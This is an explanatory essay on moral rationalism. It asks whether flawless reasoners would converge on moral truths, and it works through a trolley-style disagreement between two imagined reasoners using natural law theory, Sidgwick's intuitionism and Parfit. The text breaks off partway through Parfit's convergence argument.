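# Ideal Reasoners and Moral Knowledge: Could Perfect Logic Settle Moral Questions?

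## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Moral rationalism is the view that people can know moral truths by reason alone, or that moral truths give every rational agent reasons to act. It belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are, whether any are true, and how anyone could find out. Much of the debate concerns the ideal reasoner, an imagined figure who makes no errors of reasoning and, on most accounts, also knows all the relevant non-moral facts. Some philosophers think all ideal reasoners would reach the same moral conclusions, while others think two of them could start from the same facts and still disagree about what is right.

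Clara and Tomas are two such reasoners. A runaway tram is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Clara and Tomas both know how fast the tram is going, what the six people hope to do with their lives, who will grieve for whom, and whether anyone will later copy the act. Clara judges that a bystander may push the man, but Tomas judges that this would be wrong. Neither has miscounted or skipped a step in their reasoning. The question is whether one of them has still made a mistake and, if so, what it is.

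### Validity, soundness and the a priori

Clara argues that it is permissible to do whatever saves the most lives and that pushing the man saves the most lives, so it is permissible to push him. Tomas argues that it is impermissible to kill an innocent person who has not agreed to die and that pushing the man kills such a person, so it is impermissible to push him. An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. *Are There Moral Truths?* (Streumer, 2020) applies this test to moral arguments. Clara's and Tomas's arguments are both valid. An argument is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The two arguments cannot both be sound, because their conclusions contradict each other.

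So if the question has a true answer, at least one of the two reasoners holds a false premise. Both know the facts, so any false premise must be one of the general principles they began with. Neither derivation gives any evidence about which principle is true. The shared facts cannot settle that either if David Hume was right that, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, "an 'ought' cannot be derived from an 'is.'"

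Clara and Tomas already have everything that observation could give them. If one of them can still discover a mistake, the discovery must be a priori, meaning that it comes from thinking rather than observation, like the knowledge that there is no largest prime number. This is why philosophers so often compare ethics with mathematics, and why it matters so much whether thinking can establish moral principles.

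A less obvious possibility is that Clara and Tomas do not really disagree. Streumer imagines two people who use the word "permissible" by different tests: one applies it to acts that maximise happiness, the other to acts that maximise happiness without killing anyone. If the word names whichever natural property guides a speaker's use of it, one speaker can truly call euthanasia permissible while the other truly denies it, because they are talking about different properties. Streumer counts this result against that theory of the word's meaning, because people who argue about euthanasia think that someone is mistaken, unlike people who differ over the taste of peanut butter. Clara and Tomas would presumably also think that one of them is mistaken about the man on the bridge.

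### What powers does an ideal reasoner have?

Philosophers have included at least five different powers in the idea of a "flawless" reasoner. Adding them one at a time shows how much the question changes.

If Clara knew every logical consequence of her beliefs, she would see at once that her principle also permits a surgeon to kill a healthy visitor and share out the organs among five dying patients. If she believes that the surgeon must not do this, her beliefs conflict, and she can either accept the surgery or give up the principle. Cullity and Gaut (1997), in *Introduction*, describe the general pattern: someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must either draw the conclusion or abandon a premise. Consistency requires Clara to do one or the other but does not determine which. So far the question is only whether a person's moral beliefs are consistent, and two sets of beliefs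 can each be consistent while contradicting each other.

The ideal reasoner also knows all the non-moral facts. This knowledge would settle many ordinary moral arguments, because they rest on disputed facts, such as whether a punishment deters anyone. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) describes a hotel guest who wrongly thinks the building is burning. It may be rational for the guest to jump from the window into a canal, yet the guest has no reason to jump. What is rational can differ from what there is reason to do when a person is ignorant of the relevant facts, but on Parfit's account the two coincide once the person knows them. The question about Clara and Tomas is therefore about what there is reason to do, not whether ignorance excuses a choice. The reasoner's knowledge must be limited to non-moral facts, because a reasoner who knew the moral facts too would already know whether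 a bystander may push the man, and there would be no need to ask how it reasoned.

Vivid imagination is a stranger addition, because it makes the question partly about how a particular kind of mind would respond to what it pictures. People can know that five strangers will die and feel almost nothing. Picturing the last seconds on the track, or the fall as the man would experience it, may change what they want. But two people with different temperaments might imagine the same scene equally well, and one might become more committed to saving the five while the other became more horrified by the push. It is hard to say which of them has made a mistake of *reasoning*.

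Coherence among desires sounds closer to logic. It includes having transitive preferences (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and intending the means to one's ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, many philosophers read the rule about means and ends as a ban on a combination of attitudes, so a person can satisfy it by intending the means or by giving up the end. Rules of this kind do not determine which ends to have. Clara wants above all that as many people as possible survive, Tomas wants above all that nobody kill an innocent person, and both can be perfectly coherent. The same entry questions theories that define a person's reasons by what that person would want if fully coherent. Either these theories give startling verdicts, for instance about a coherent torturer, or their defenders have included moral assumptions in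 the meaning of "coherent" without saying so.

The last power is having the right ends. Suppose that an ideal reasoner, by definition, cares about the things worth caring about, in the right proportions. Then Clara is not an ideal reasoner if those proportions forbid the push, and Tomas is not if they permit it. If the right ends are the same for everyone and precise enough to cover the case, all ideal reasoners agree, because the definition excludes anyone who would disagree. But this definition violates a constraint that Ben-Moshe states in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*: if a theory explains rightness by how judges respond under certain conditions, it cannot define those conditions as the ones in which judges get the right results, because that would be circular. There may well be right ends, but then an account of which ends they are explains what is right, and the ideal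 reasoner adds nothing to it.

Cullity and Gaut report wide agreement that a consideration gives someone a reason to act only if it would motivate that person when thinking fully rationally and with full knowledge. Followers of Hume, Aristotle and Kant can all accept this formula, so it is easy to miss how far apart they are. They disagree about which powers a fully rational person has, and so reach very different conclusions about what reasons people have.

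### Procedural and substantive rationality

The most important distinction in the list is between the last item, substantive rationality, and those before it. Procedural rationality is reasoning well from whatever beliefs and desires one starts with, so it requires no particular conclusion in advance. Substantive rationality also requires having certain ends, such as avoiding one's own future pain. For example, a man might know that he will be in agony next year and be able to prevent it with a phone call, but not care, now or on reflection. If his other desires fit with this indifference, he is procedurally rational, but he is still irrational on a substantive theory.

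The two standards reflect two accounts of where reasons come from. What Parfit calls desire-based theories hold that reasons for acting come from a person's desires or aims. In one version, we have a reason to do something if and only if we would be motivated to do it after informed deliberation. Value-based theories hold that reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, so there are reasons for having a desire in the first place. Parfit holds the value-based view. On the desire-based view, the man who ignores next year's agony may have no reason to pick up the phone.

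Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, draws a closely related distinction between structural rationality, which is coherence among one's attitudes, and substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to one's reasons. He uses it to criticize a famous argument by Philippa Foot. Foot observed that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey its rules is a villain, but he is not inconsistent and need not defeat any of his own purposes. She concluded that moral requirements do not necessarily give people reasons. Worsnip replies that the argument uses "irrational" in two senses. If morality does give everyone reasons, then ignoring it is substantively irrational. Foot's villain is not structurally irrational, but he can still be ignoring excellent reasons.

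Worsnip also separates several claims called moral rationalism, including that reason can discover moral truths, that anyone morally required to do something has a reason to do it, and that serious immorality is irrational. A philosopher can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, Tomas might prove that pushing the man is wrong, and a listener might understand and accept the proof but still wonder why that should matter to her. Setting aside people who are blamelessly ignorant of morality, Worsnip holds that gross immorality is substantively irrational but need not be structurally irrational. This seems to fit the bridge case well. If pushing is a grave wrong, Clara could be failing to respond to a reason even though her beliefs and desires are coherent.

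### Does the ideal reasoner detect moral truth or make it?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, generalises the question to any property and any class of judges. For ideal reasoners, the question is whether they judge the push wrong because it is wrong, or whether it is wrong because they would judge it so.

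The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out that everyone could believe a diamond is not made of carbon and be mistaken, but if everyone thought it was worth more than $1,000, it would be. If ideal reasoners *detect* moral truth, wrongness is like being made of carbon. Their verdicts are evidence, perhaps the best available, but in principle they could all be wrong together. If their verdicts *constitute* moral truth, wrongness is more like the diamond's price, except that ideal judges set it instead of actual buyers. Roderick Firth's account is of this second kind, because it defines moral terms by the reactions of an ideal observer.

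On the detecting view, the disagreement between Clara and Tomas shows that their shared powers don't guarantee that they will find the answer. There may still be an answer, as there was a fact about carbon before anyone did chemistry. On the constituting view, the disagreement affects what is true, because there is no further fact for either of them to have missed. A defender of this view must then say that the push is wrong relative to one kind of reasoner and permissible relative to another, that it is neither wrong nor permissible, or that Clara or Tomas was not an ideal reasoner. The last reply is circular in the way Ben-Moshe describes unless the defender can give an independent account of the reasoner's flaw.

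Walden explains why people find both answers attractive but neither comfortable. They want morality to be humane, meaning grounded in human life and within human reach, but also aspirational, meaning greater than their own prejudices. Truths that hold whatever anyone thinks might make morality aspirational but less humane, and truths that judges create might do the reverse. Making the judges *ideal* is an attempt to have both, because an ideal judge can correct any actual person. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questions whether the constituting view is entitled to idealize its judges. It makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the watch tracks a time that does not depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, that reason would disappear. Someone who says that verdicts make moral truth therefore needs a different explanation of why only well-informed and careful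 verdicts count.

### Three things "settle" can mean

Settling a moral question may mean finding the true answer, bringing everyone to the same answer, or deciding what to do. Each of these can happen without the others.

People can agree on a moral belief without its being true. Streumer asks the reader to suppose that everyone thinks euthanasia permissible, that it maximises happiness, that happiness guides everyone's use of the word "permissible", and that everyone approves of acts that maximise it. Some philosophers think this is enough to make the belief true. Others think the belief is true only if a further moral property is present, and some of those add that no such property exists. People can also disagree when one of them is right, as Tomas could be while Clara reasons impeccably from a false principle to a false conclusion.

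Decision is even more independent of the other two questions. The tram will reach the five in thirty seconds, and a bystander who asks both reasoners for advice must push or not push. A committee can vote on a rule for such cases while its members still disagree about the ethics, and a person can become convinced that an act is right and then fail to intend it, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will. So a procedure that produces decisions, even fair ones, may leave the other two questions unresolved. Most of the philosophers discussed below seek truth. Several of them hope to reach it through convergence, in which all ideal reasoners arrive at the same moral beliefs or the same intrinsic desires (desires for something for its own sake). For them, a lasting split between Clara and Tomas would be a serious problem.

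The main positions are these:

- Natural law theorists hold that reason can find binding moral principles in human nature and human goods.
- Intuitionists hold that some moral principles are self-evident, so that understanding them is sufficient reason to believe them.
- Immanuel Kant and, more recently, Christine Korsgaard argue that duties follow from being a rational agent, whatever that agent happens to want.
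- Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of self-contradiction, accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being.
- Rational reconstruction takes the moral judgements people already make and restates them as an explicit, consistent system of principles.
- Ideal observer theorists say that the right act is the one a fully informed, impartial judge would approve.
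- Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, holds that beliefs about what is right are beliefs about what everyone would want if fully rational, and grants that if no such shared desires exist, talk of obligation rests on a false presupposition.
- Humeans reply that reason finds facts and means but does not choose ultimate ends, so that Clara and Tomas could differ for ever with neither of them at fault.

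## Natural law: what right reason finds in human nature

Natural law theorists think Clara and Tomas can do more than check their principles for consistency. They hold that all human beings share a nature, that certain things are good for any creature with that nature, and that clear thinking can show what those things are and how to respond to them. Despite its name, the theory mainly concerns how to reason about what to do, and only secondarily courts and statutes. The standard version comes from Thomas Aquinas's *Treatise on Law (QQ 90-94)*, part of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*.

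### From one precept to many rules

Aquinas compares practical reasoning, which ends in action, with theoretical reasoning about what is the case. All theoretical reasoning depends on the principle that nobody can affirm and deny the same thing at the same time. Practical reasoning starts from the principle that "good is to be done and pursued, and evil is to be avoided." Aquinas calls both principles self-evident, because anyone who understands their terms needs no further proof. Self-evident truths need not be obvious to everyone. For example, he says that only people who understand that angels have no bodies find it self-evident that angels do not occupy a place. Henry Sidgwick later claimed self-evidence for different moral principles.

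Clara and Tomas can both accept this precept, because it does not tell them what is good. Aquinas identifies what is good from natural inclinations, whose objects reason grasps as good. Human beings share with everything else a tendency to keep existing, so whatever preserves human life belongs to natural law. They share with other animals the tendency to mate and raise their young. As rational creatures they also want to know the truth about God and to live in society, and from this Aquinas gets precepts against ignorance and against offending one's neighbours. Germain Grisez warned in *The First Principle of Practical Reason* (1965) against reading the specific precepts as conclusions from the first one, because he read Aquinas as having many self-evident principles. This seems right, since nothing about life or knowledge follows from "do good" alone.

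Aquinas describes two ways of deriving further rules from these principles in the next question of the *Summa* (New Advent's *Question 95. Human law*). One is deduction. For example, if people should harm nobody, they must not kill. The other is what Aquinas calls determination. A builder who has to build a house must still choose its shape, and a legislator who knows that wrongdoers deserve punishment must still choose between, say, a fine and a prison term. Deduced rules have some of the force of natural law, but the choice of a penalty has only the force of human law. Two perfect legislators could therefore write different penal codes without either making a mistake.

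The dispute on the bridge is different, because Clara permits the act that Tomas forbids. Aquinas sides with Tomas, since he holds that killing an innocent person is always wrong. But Clara could cite the same text and argue that if whatever preserves human life belongs to natural law, then so does a push that preserves five lives. Mark Murphy explains Aquinas's answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002, revised April 2025). An act is right only if it is in no way defective, and an act that aims against a good, as murder does, is defective whatever good comes of it. Murphy adds that Aquinas gives no obvious master principle for identifying defects. So Aquinas does not clearly derive Tomas's key premise from anything else.

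### Returning a deposit, and why people disagree

Aquinas explains moral disagreement by comparing ethics with geometry. It is true for everyone that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, although not everyone knows it. General moral principles also hold for everyone, and Aquinas thinks that everyone knows them. But detailed moral conclusions can be true in most cases and false in a few.

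His example is property held for someone else. Aquinas infers that people should return what others have entrusted to them, because they should act according to reason. But suppose a neighbour leaves a chest of weapons with Tomas for safekeeping, then wants it back in order to fight against Tomas's country. Returning the weapons would do harm and so would be unreasonable, and Tomas should keep them. In *Question 57*, from a later part of the *Summa*, Aquinas adds the case of a madman who asks for his deposit, and says that the rule would have no exceptions if human wills were always good. Making the rule more detailed, by requiring people to return deposits in a certain way or with a certain guarantee, gives it more ways to fail, because each added condition may be wrong for the case.

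This limits what deduction can do. "Everyone should always return deposits" and "this is a deposit" together entail that Tomas should return the weapons. That conclusion is false, so the universal rule must be false too. People should usually return deposits, but no verdict about this chest follows from that. Tomas has to recognise that his case is an exception, which takes judgement as well as logic, so a reasoner who was ideal only in making no logical errors could still return the weapons. As Murphy points out, Aquinas agrees with Aristotle that the details of a situation always go beyond the rules, so people need virtues to act well.

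Aquinas also thinks that passion or bad habits can corrupt people's reason, so that they fail to know a moral conclusion that does apply to them. He cites Julius Caesar's report that the Germans did not consider theft wrong. Ideal reasoners would not have this problem. If Clara and Tomas both knew what the neighbour was planning and both had good judgement, they would presumably both keep the weapons. So on Aquinas's theory, ideal reasoners would agree, at least where the answer is not a matter of determination. But his explanation of why actual people disagree is hard to test, because whenever two people disagree about a conclusion, he can say that passion or habit has misled one of them. He needs some independent way to tell which one.

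### Does reason reveal a duty or create it?

For Aquinas, natural law is part of God's plan for creation. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius defended natural law against Carneades, an ancient sceptic who argued that people made laws for their own advantage and that every animal naturally seeks its own advantage, so justice is either unreal or foolish. In *The Preliminary Discourse Concerning the Certainty of Right* (1625), Grotius replied that human beings also want to live peacefully with one another, and can understand general principles and act on them. He traced several duties to this sociability, including leaving other people's property alone, keeping promises and repairing damage. He wrote that all of this would hold even if we granted "that there is no God", although he thought it very wicked to grant it. He also held that God cannot make an intrinsically evil act stop being evil, as Eric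 Mack notes in the Online Library of Liberty's *God, Grotius, and Moral Truth*.

Suarez reports in *De Legibus* that Gregory of Rimini had claimed, before Grotius, that right reason would still show lying to be bad if God did not exist. He places William of Ockham at the other extreme, for holding that no act is bad unless God forbids it and that God could make any bad act good by commanding it. Suarez accepts neither view. He agrees that some acts are bad in themselves, but he denies that recognising this is enough to put anyone under an obligation. A teacher who explains which acts are bad has not made a law, and a person with no authority could make the same judgement. According to Suarez, obligation arises because God wills that people do what reason recommends.

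Jean Barbeyrac, who edited Grotius in the eighteenth century, made a similar objection. He allowed that reason can show which acts suit human nature, but argued that it cannot impose a duty, because people who bind themselves can release themselves at will. Mack replies in the second part of *God, Grotius, and Moral Truth* that God's commands seem to add only a prospect of reward and punishment. That prospect gives people a self-interested reason to obey, which Barbeyrac insists cannot create an obligation. Mack's reply works less well if God has a right to command and does not merely threaten, but then anyone defending Barbeyrac must explain where that right comes from.

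This is related to Socrates' question about the pious, but it matters less for moral knowledge than one might expect, because Suarez and Barbeyrac agree with Grotius that reason can discover which acts are fitting. Suarez also thinks that God cannot fail to forbid what is contrary to reason, so a reasoner who knew that God existed could infer the prohibition from the badness of the act. They disagree about what makes an unreasonable act a violation of duty. Murphy describes a recent version of this dispute. Joseph Raz thinks that to have an obligation is to have reasons with a special structure, including reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Stephen Darwall thinks that someone must also have the standing to demand the act. A natural lawyer who agrees with Darwall can say that God has this standing, or that other people do. Either way, the theory needs an account of standing, and it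 is not clear that human nature and human goods can provide one.

### Basic goods without inference from facts

If human nature is a set of facts, critics ask how anyone can get from it to a statement about what people ought to do. The best-known modern natural lawyers agree that this cannot be done by deduction from facts alone. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, point out that one can infer "This act ought to be done" from "This is the act an honest person would do", but only because honesty already involves a moral norm. Since valid reasoning does not add what is missing from the premises, they conclude that theories of human nature cannot supply the first principles of morality. (The formal results on this point are more complicated.)

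Grisez and colleagues look for goods that need no further reason. Clara may say that she entered a contest to win, that she wanted to win for the prize, and that she wanted the prize for what she would do with it. If someone keeps asking why, the answers eventually reach something worth having for itself. Grisez and colleagues list seven kinds of these basic goods: life and health; knowledge and aesthetic experience; skilled work and play; harmony with other people; inner peace; harmony among one's judgements, choices and conduct; and peace with God or some other source of meaning greater than human beings. People come to understand that these things are good from their inclinations, but without using those inclinations as premises in an argument. A curious child who gets an answer can grasp that knowing is worthwhile without first proving anything about human nature.

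This is not yet a moral theory, because wrongdoers pursue basic goods too. Grisez and colleagues read Aquinas's first precept as a ban on pointless action, and a murder can have a purpose. Morality adds the stronger requirement that reasons from the basic goods, and nothing else, shape a person's practical thinking, so that "to be morally good is precisely to be completely reasonable." They describe a reader who finds a new novel on a library's reserve shelf, throws away its six-month waiting list and takes the book home. The pleasure of reading it is a real benefit, but the reader knows that people cannot live in harmony if they treat others as they would not want to be treated. The reader can ignore this only out of eagerness, helped by excuses such as not having used the library much lately.

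This makes the ideal reasoner substantively rational, because such a reasoner must care about particular goods. The definition is not circular as long as someone can identify those goods without already knowing which acts are right. It is less clear that the goods are enough to condemn the reader. Grisez and colleagues say that basic goods have "no proper names attached to them", so another person's enjoyment of the novel is a reason for action just as the reader's own is. But an egoist could accept this and still deny that the two reasons are equally strong. In an earlier book Grisez held that people should make only choices compatible with "integral human fulfillment", because a first principle of morality should leave room for every way of living that might contribute to a complete human community. Murphy objects that this assumes too much, since we can't tell in advance from the list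 of goods that the right response to them must aim at such a community.

### Goods that cannot be ranked on one scale

Clara's principle is to save the most lives, and she applies it by counting. John Finnis argues against this in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He holds that basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that one instance of a basic good is never worth more than another, or less, or the same. Destroying such a good for no further purpose would be unreasonable because it would treat the good as worthless. Destroying it to bring about another would make sense only if the other were worth more, which it never is. Finnis concludes that nobody may ever intentionally destroy a basic good, whatever else the act would achieve. If pushing the man is an intentional attack on his life, Tomas is right, and Clara is wrong to assume that the value of some lives can be weighed against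 the value of others.

Clara may deny that she intends the man's death. She might say that she needs his body to stop the tram and would be delighted if he survived. Tomas could reply that nobody can intend to put a man in front of a tram without intending what the tram will do to him. They both accept Finnis's rule but still disagree about the push.

Incommensurability also causes trouble in cases that involve no killing. If a lifeboat can reach either five swimmers or one, most people think the pilot should go to the five. But if no life or group of lives is worth more than another, it is hard to say why. A natural lawyer could appeal to fairness and ask what all six would have wanted before they knew which of them would be swimming alone. That supports saving the five without adding up the value of lives. But the six people in the tram case might also have chosen a policy of pushing, since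 each would have been more likely to be on the track than on the bridge. The natural lawyer then has to insist that the ban on intentional killing takes priority over what everyone would have chosen.

Grisez and colleagues distinguish two claims about incommensurability. The first is that basic goods such as health and knowledge cannot be measured on one scale. If they could, they would have to be the same kind of thing or both reduce to something more basic, so they would not be separate basic goods. The second is that particular options can also be incommensurable. Someone deciding between a holiday at the beach and one in the mountains may have the same reasons for wanting either, yet each place offers something the other lacks.

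A perfect reasoner would therefore often have more than one permissible choice. Suppose Clara could spend her life treating patients or studying the stars, but not both, and nobody has a special claim on her help. Each life responds to a basic good, and neither contains everything the other offers. Even with complete knowledge, she would find no fact that made one the only correct choice. She could choose medicine and Tomas astronomy, and each could agree that the other had chosen well, so ideal reasoners can share all their moral beliefs and still live very differently.

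Incommensurable options need not all be permissible. Grisez and colleagues apply the same claim to committing adultery and remaining faithful, since each has some appeal that the other lacks, but they don't think both are permissible. Moral principles first exclude the unreasonable options, and people may choose freely among the rest. This explains why two ideal reasoners might choose different careers, but it does not help with the bridge, where Clara and Tomas disagree about which options morality excludes.

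### Which inclinations point to what is good?

People want power and prestige at least as much as they want beauty or theoretical knowledge, but most natural law theorists leave power and prestige off their lists of basic goods. Murphy treats this as a serious difficulty for anyone who identifies goods by starting from what people tend to pursue. If we use reason to approve of curiosity and reject the wish to dominate, we seem to know already which inclinations aim at something good. Aquinas says that inclinations belong to natural law insofar as reason rules them, which excludes the wish to dominate but also means that the inclinations are not the standard for what is good.

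Grisez and colleagues can reply that they never claimed to deduce goods from inclinations. They can add that people who are asked why they want power or wealth usually mention something else that it allows them to do. This is plausible for most ambitious people but less convincing for a man who simply enjoys having others obey him. Grisez and colleagues would probably say that he has a feeling but no reason, and he could say the same about someone who collects facts for their own sake. They would answer that anyone who argues that truth is merely useful must already treat knowing the truth as good in itself. But people also argue to win or to earn a living, so arguing does not by itself commit anyone to valuing truth for its own sake.

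Other natural lawyers do start from a study of human nature. They say that something is good for human beings if it completes them as the kind of creature they are, much as deep roots are good for an oak. This would let them reject an inclination that damages people, however common it is. But they need a bridge principle connecting what completes people with what people should pursue, and a way to tell which human capacities count, since people are capable of cruelty as well as friendship. And if the basic goods are supposed to be common knowledge, it is odd that learning about them should require metaphysics, which most people have never studied.

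Murphy suggests that the two approaches may work better together. What people already recognise as good could support the bridge principles, and the study of human nature could then correct what people recognise. This is a reasonable way to inquire, but it gives up on a proof from one secure starting point. It resembles rational reconstruction, which also begins with judgements people already hold. Natural lawyers, however, claim to be discovering what is good for human beings whether or not anyone has judged it so.

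The lists of goods differ as well. Finnis named seven basic goods in 1980, and Murphy named nine in 2001, including happiness. T. D. J. Chappell's list of ten includes pleasure and the avoidance of pain, which Grisez and colleagues exclude. Everyone in this debate agrees that a person has a reason not to touch a hot stove. Some natural lawyers think the reason is simply the pain, while others think pain matters because it disturbs a person's inner peace. Murphy explains such disputes by suggesting that people may share an implicit knowledge of what is good and still find it hard to put into words. This seems fair, since native speakers can use a language well and still argue about its grammar.

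That explanation is less helpful when natural lawyers disagree about what to do. Thomas Hobbes also believed in natural laws that reason can discover, but he based them all on self-preservation. Some recent theologians, known as proportionalists, accept a natural law account of human goods but think an act's consequences can justify it even when it harms one of those goods. Finnis thinks no consequences could justify intentionally destroying a basic good. A proportionalist Clara could accept every item on Finnis's list, agree with Tomas about what makes a human life go well, and still push the man.

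## Self-evident moral principles and the comparison with mathematics

Clara and Tomas can agree about what makes a human life go well and still start from different principles about killing. Intuitionists think that we can judge such principles directly by reason, as we judge the axioms of mathematics. If the intuitionists are right, either Clara or Tomas has mistaken a plausible principle for a self-evident one.

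### What Locke's definitions prove

John Locke claimed in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that people could demonstrate moral truths as they demonstrate theorems in geometry. Philosophy Pages' *A Guide to Locke's Essay* explains that ideas such as theft and ownership, like the idea of a triangle, do not have to match anything in the world, so people can know exactly what these ideas contain and work out the relations between them. Locke's example was "Where there is no Property, there is no Injustice", which he thought was as certain as anything in Euclid.

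Locke defines property as a right to something and injustice as the violation of such a right, so if nobody has a right to anything, there is no injustice. A landlord can accept this proof, and so can someone who thinks that nobody can rightfully own land, because it does not show whether anyone owns anything. The proof also depends on Locke's definition of injustice. If injustice meant treating people unequally without good reason, it could exist among people who owned nothing. Locke could reply that this is a different idea with the same name, but no definition can settle which idea matters morally. Similarly, if Tomas defined murder as the wrongful killing of an innocent person and proved that murder is always wrong, Clara would agree but say that pushing the man is not murder.

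Samuel Clarke relied less on definitions. In his 1705 lectures, he held that some acts fit a situation and others do not, and that we perceive this fitness by reason, as we perceive proportions between quantities. He compared a man who treats others in a way he would think unreasonable if they did it to him to someone who says that one number equals another but the second does not equal the first. Richard Price argued in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758) that right and wrong are simple ideas that nobody can define, and that we perceive them through the understanding, not through feeling. Price's view avoids Locke's difficulty, but he has no proof to offer when two people report different perceptions.

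### Sidgwick's four tests

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick believed in moral intuitions but distrusted most reports of them. As Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), points out, people can see at a glance what is polite as clearly as they see what is right, although custom alone determines what is polite. Strong feelings can also pass for insights. He therefore proposed four conditions that a principle must meet before anyone treats it as self-evident with the highest certainty:

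1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection, which can expose the influence of desire, habit and authority.
3. It is consistent with every other principle that the person accepts as self-evident.
4. Other people do not deny it, or there is some reason to think that those who deny it are the ones making the mistake.

Sidgwick thought that most familiar moral rules are not self-evident. Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but not about exactly what that requires. Suppose Tomas promises to lend his brother money, and then either learns that his brother lied about what it was for or loses his own job. People disagree about whether he must still lend the money, and a rule with enough exceptions to cover all such cases no longer seems self-evident. Skelton, in *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions*, summarises Sidgwick's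 complaint that the rules of common sense are unclear, clear but disputed, or in conflict with one another.

Under Sidgwick's fourth test, if someone contradicts him and he has no more reason to suspect a mistake in that person's mind than in his own, he cannot remain certain. Clara has no reason to think that Tomas is confused or biased, and he has no reason to think that she is. Since they are equally good reasoners, their lasting disagreement prevents both from being certain of the principles they began with, even if one of the principles is true. Agreement would remove this obstacle to certainty, but for Sidgwick it would not make a principle true.

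### The axioms of justice, prudence and benevolence

A few principles did seem to Sidgwick to pass, the first of which concerns justice. It cannot be right for one person to treat another in a way that would be wrong if their positions were reversed, unless some difference between their natures or circumstances is a reasonable ground for treating them differently. Merely being two different people is not enough. Sidgwick preferred this to the Golden Rule, which he thought imprecise because someone might want a partner in wrongdoing and be willing to return the favour. He admitted that his own version does little more than put the burden of proof on anyone who treats others in a way he would complain about himself. Clara can meet that burden if she would let a bystander push her, and Tomas can meet it by refusing to push anyone.

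According to Sidgwick's axiom of prudence, a person should not care more or less about a benefit merely because of when it comes. It can still be sensible to prefer a small benefit today to a larger one next year if the larger one is uncertain. Sidgwick avoided the simpler statement that people should aim at their own good, because "good" may just mean what people should aim at, which would make the statement empty. His axiom does not assume that pleasure is the only good.

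Sidgwick derived the axiom of benevolence from two further claims. One is that, from the point of view of the universe, nobody's good matters more than anyone else's, unless more good can be had in one case than in the other. The other is that a rational being is bound to aim at good in general, not merely at some part of it. It follows that people must give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, except where it is smaller or harder to know or achieve. To Sidgwick, the principle that he should not prefer his own lesser good to another's greater good was as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals give equals.

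The second claim is more doubtful. An egoist could agree that, from the point of view of the universe, no one's good matters more than anyone else's, and still deny that he has any duty to promote other people's good. Sidgwick appealed to common sense, arguing that an ordinary person would say it is wrong to pursue one's own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness, with no gain to anyone else. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about selfishness, and nobody on the bridge is being selfish. Tomas can count each of the six lives equally and still deny that Clara may kill one person to save the other five. If benevolence means producing the most good by any available means, Tomas rejects it, and the principle fails the fourth test unless Sidgwick can find a flaw in Tomas's reasoning. If it means only giving equal weight to equal goods, it may pass, but it does not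 settle whether Clara may push. Sidgwick acknowledged that his axioms were too abstract to determine particular duties without some further method.

### When self-interest and the general good conflict

Suppose Clara is a doctor on a remote island during an epidemic. The last boat leaves tonight. If she takes it, she can expect forty more good years. If she stays, she will cure ten patients who would otherwise die, each of whom can also expect forty good years, but she will catch the disease and die within weeks. Nobody would blame her for leaving, she would soon stop thinking about the patients, and there is no life after death.

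Leaving is better for Clara by about forty years, but staying is better for everyone together because ten people would gain forty years each, instead of one person gaining them. The axiom of justice does not settle the matter if she would allow any other doctor to leave. The axiom about time does not settle it either, since she could care equally about every year of her life and still decide to give up most of them. The conflict arises because Sidgwick also accepted the stronger principle that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness for anything else. He thought the difference between one person and another is real and fundamental. Clara will live only her own forty years, and he could not see how to prove that this is irrelevant to what it is rational for her to aim at.

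Clara therefore has a reason against each choice. Staying would sacrifice her own happiness, and leaving would put her own lesser good ahead of a greater one. Sidgwick saw that the problem would disappear if God rewarded people for doing their duty, because staying would then be best for Clara too. But he had no intuition that such a reward exists, and he did not think that wanting one was evidence for it. Without such a connection between duty and interest, he concluded, practical reason is "divided against itself" in these cases, and people will follow whichever of their non-rational impulses is stronger. He left open whether the need to avoid a contradiction could justify believing in the connection, and noted that natural science may also depend on assumptions that people accept because they cannot do without them.

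By Sidgwick's third test, the contradiction shows that at least one of the two principles needs qualification. Skorupski, in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, also asks why Sidgwick examined three methods of ethics (intuitionism, egoism and impartial concern for everyone's good) and found only two grounded in practical reason. Sidgwick answered that the intuitions that survive his tests support impartial concern, so intuitionism is not a separate rival. Egoism and impartial concern still conflict, so even with nobody on the island to disagree with her, Clara could reason perfectly and find no answer.

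### Parfit's hope that moral theories will meet

Derek Parfit proposed a weaker pair of claims. In *On What Matters* (2011), he held that when one act would be better for the agent and another would be impartially better, the agent often has sufficient reason to do either. Clara could then rationally stay or leave. This removes the contradiction, but she cannot decide between the two by reason alone.

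Parfit was more hopeful about agreement on what is right. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that secular ethics is a young subject, and that nobody can yet predict whether people will come to agree about it as they do in mathematics. In the later book he tried to show that three theories usually taught as rivals already agree, like climbers who go up the same mountain on different sides. His Kantian theory requires people to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. Contractualism, which he took from T. M. Scanlon, requires them to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialism requires them to follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. In outline, his argument runs like this:

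1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
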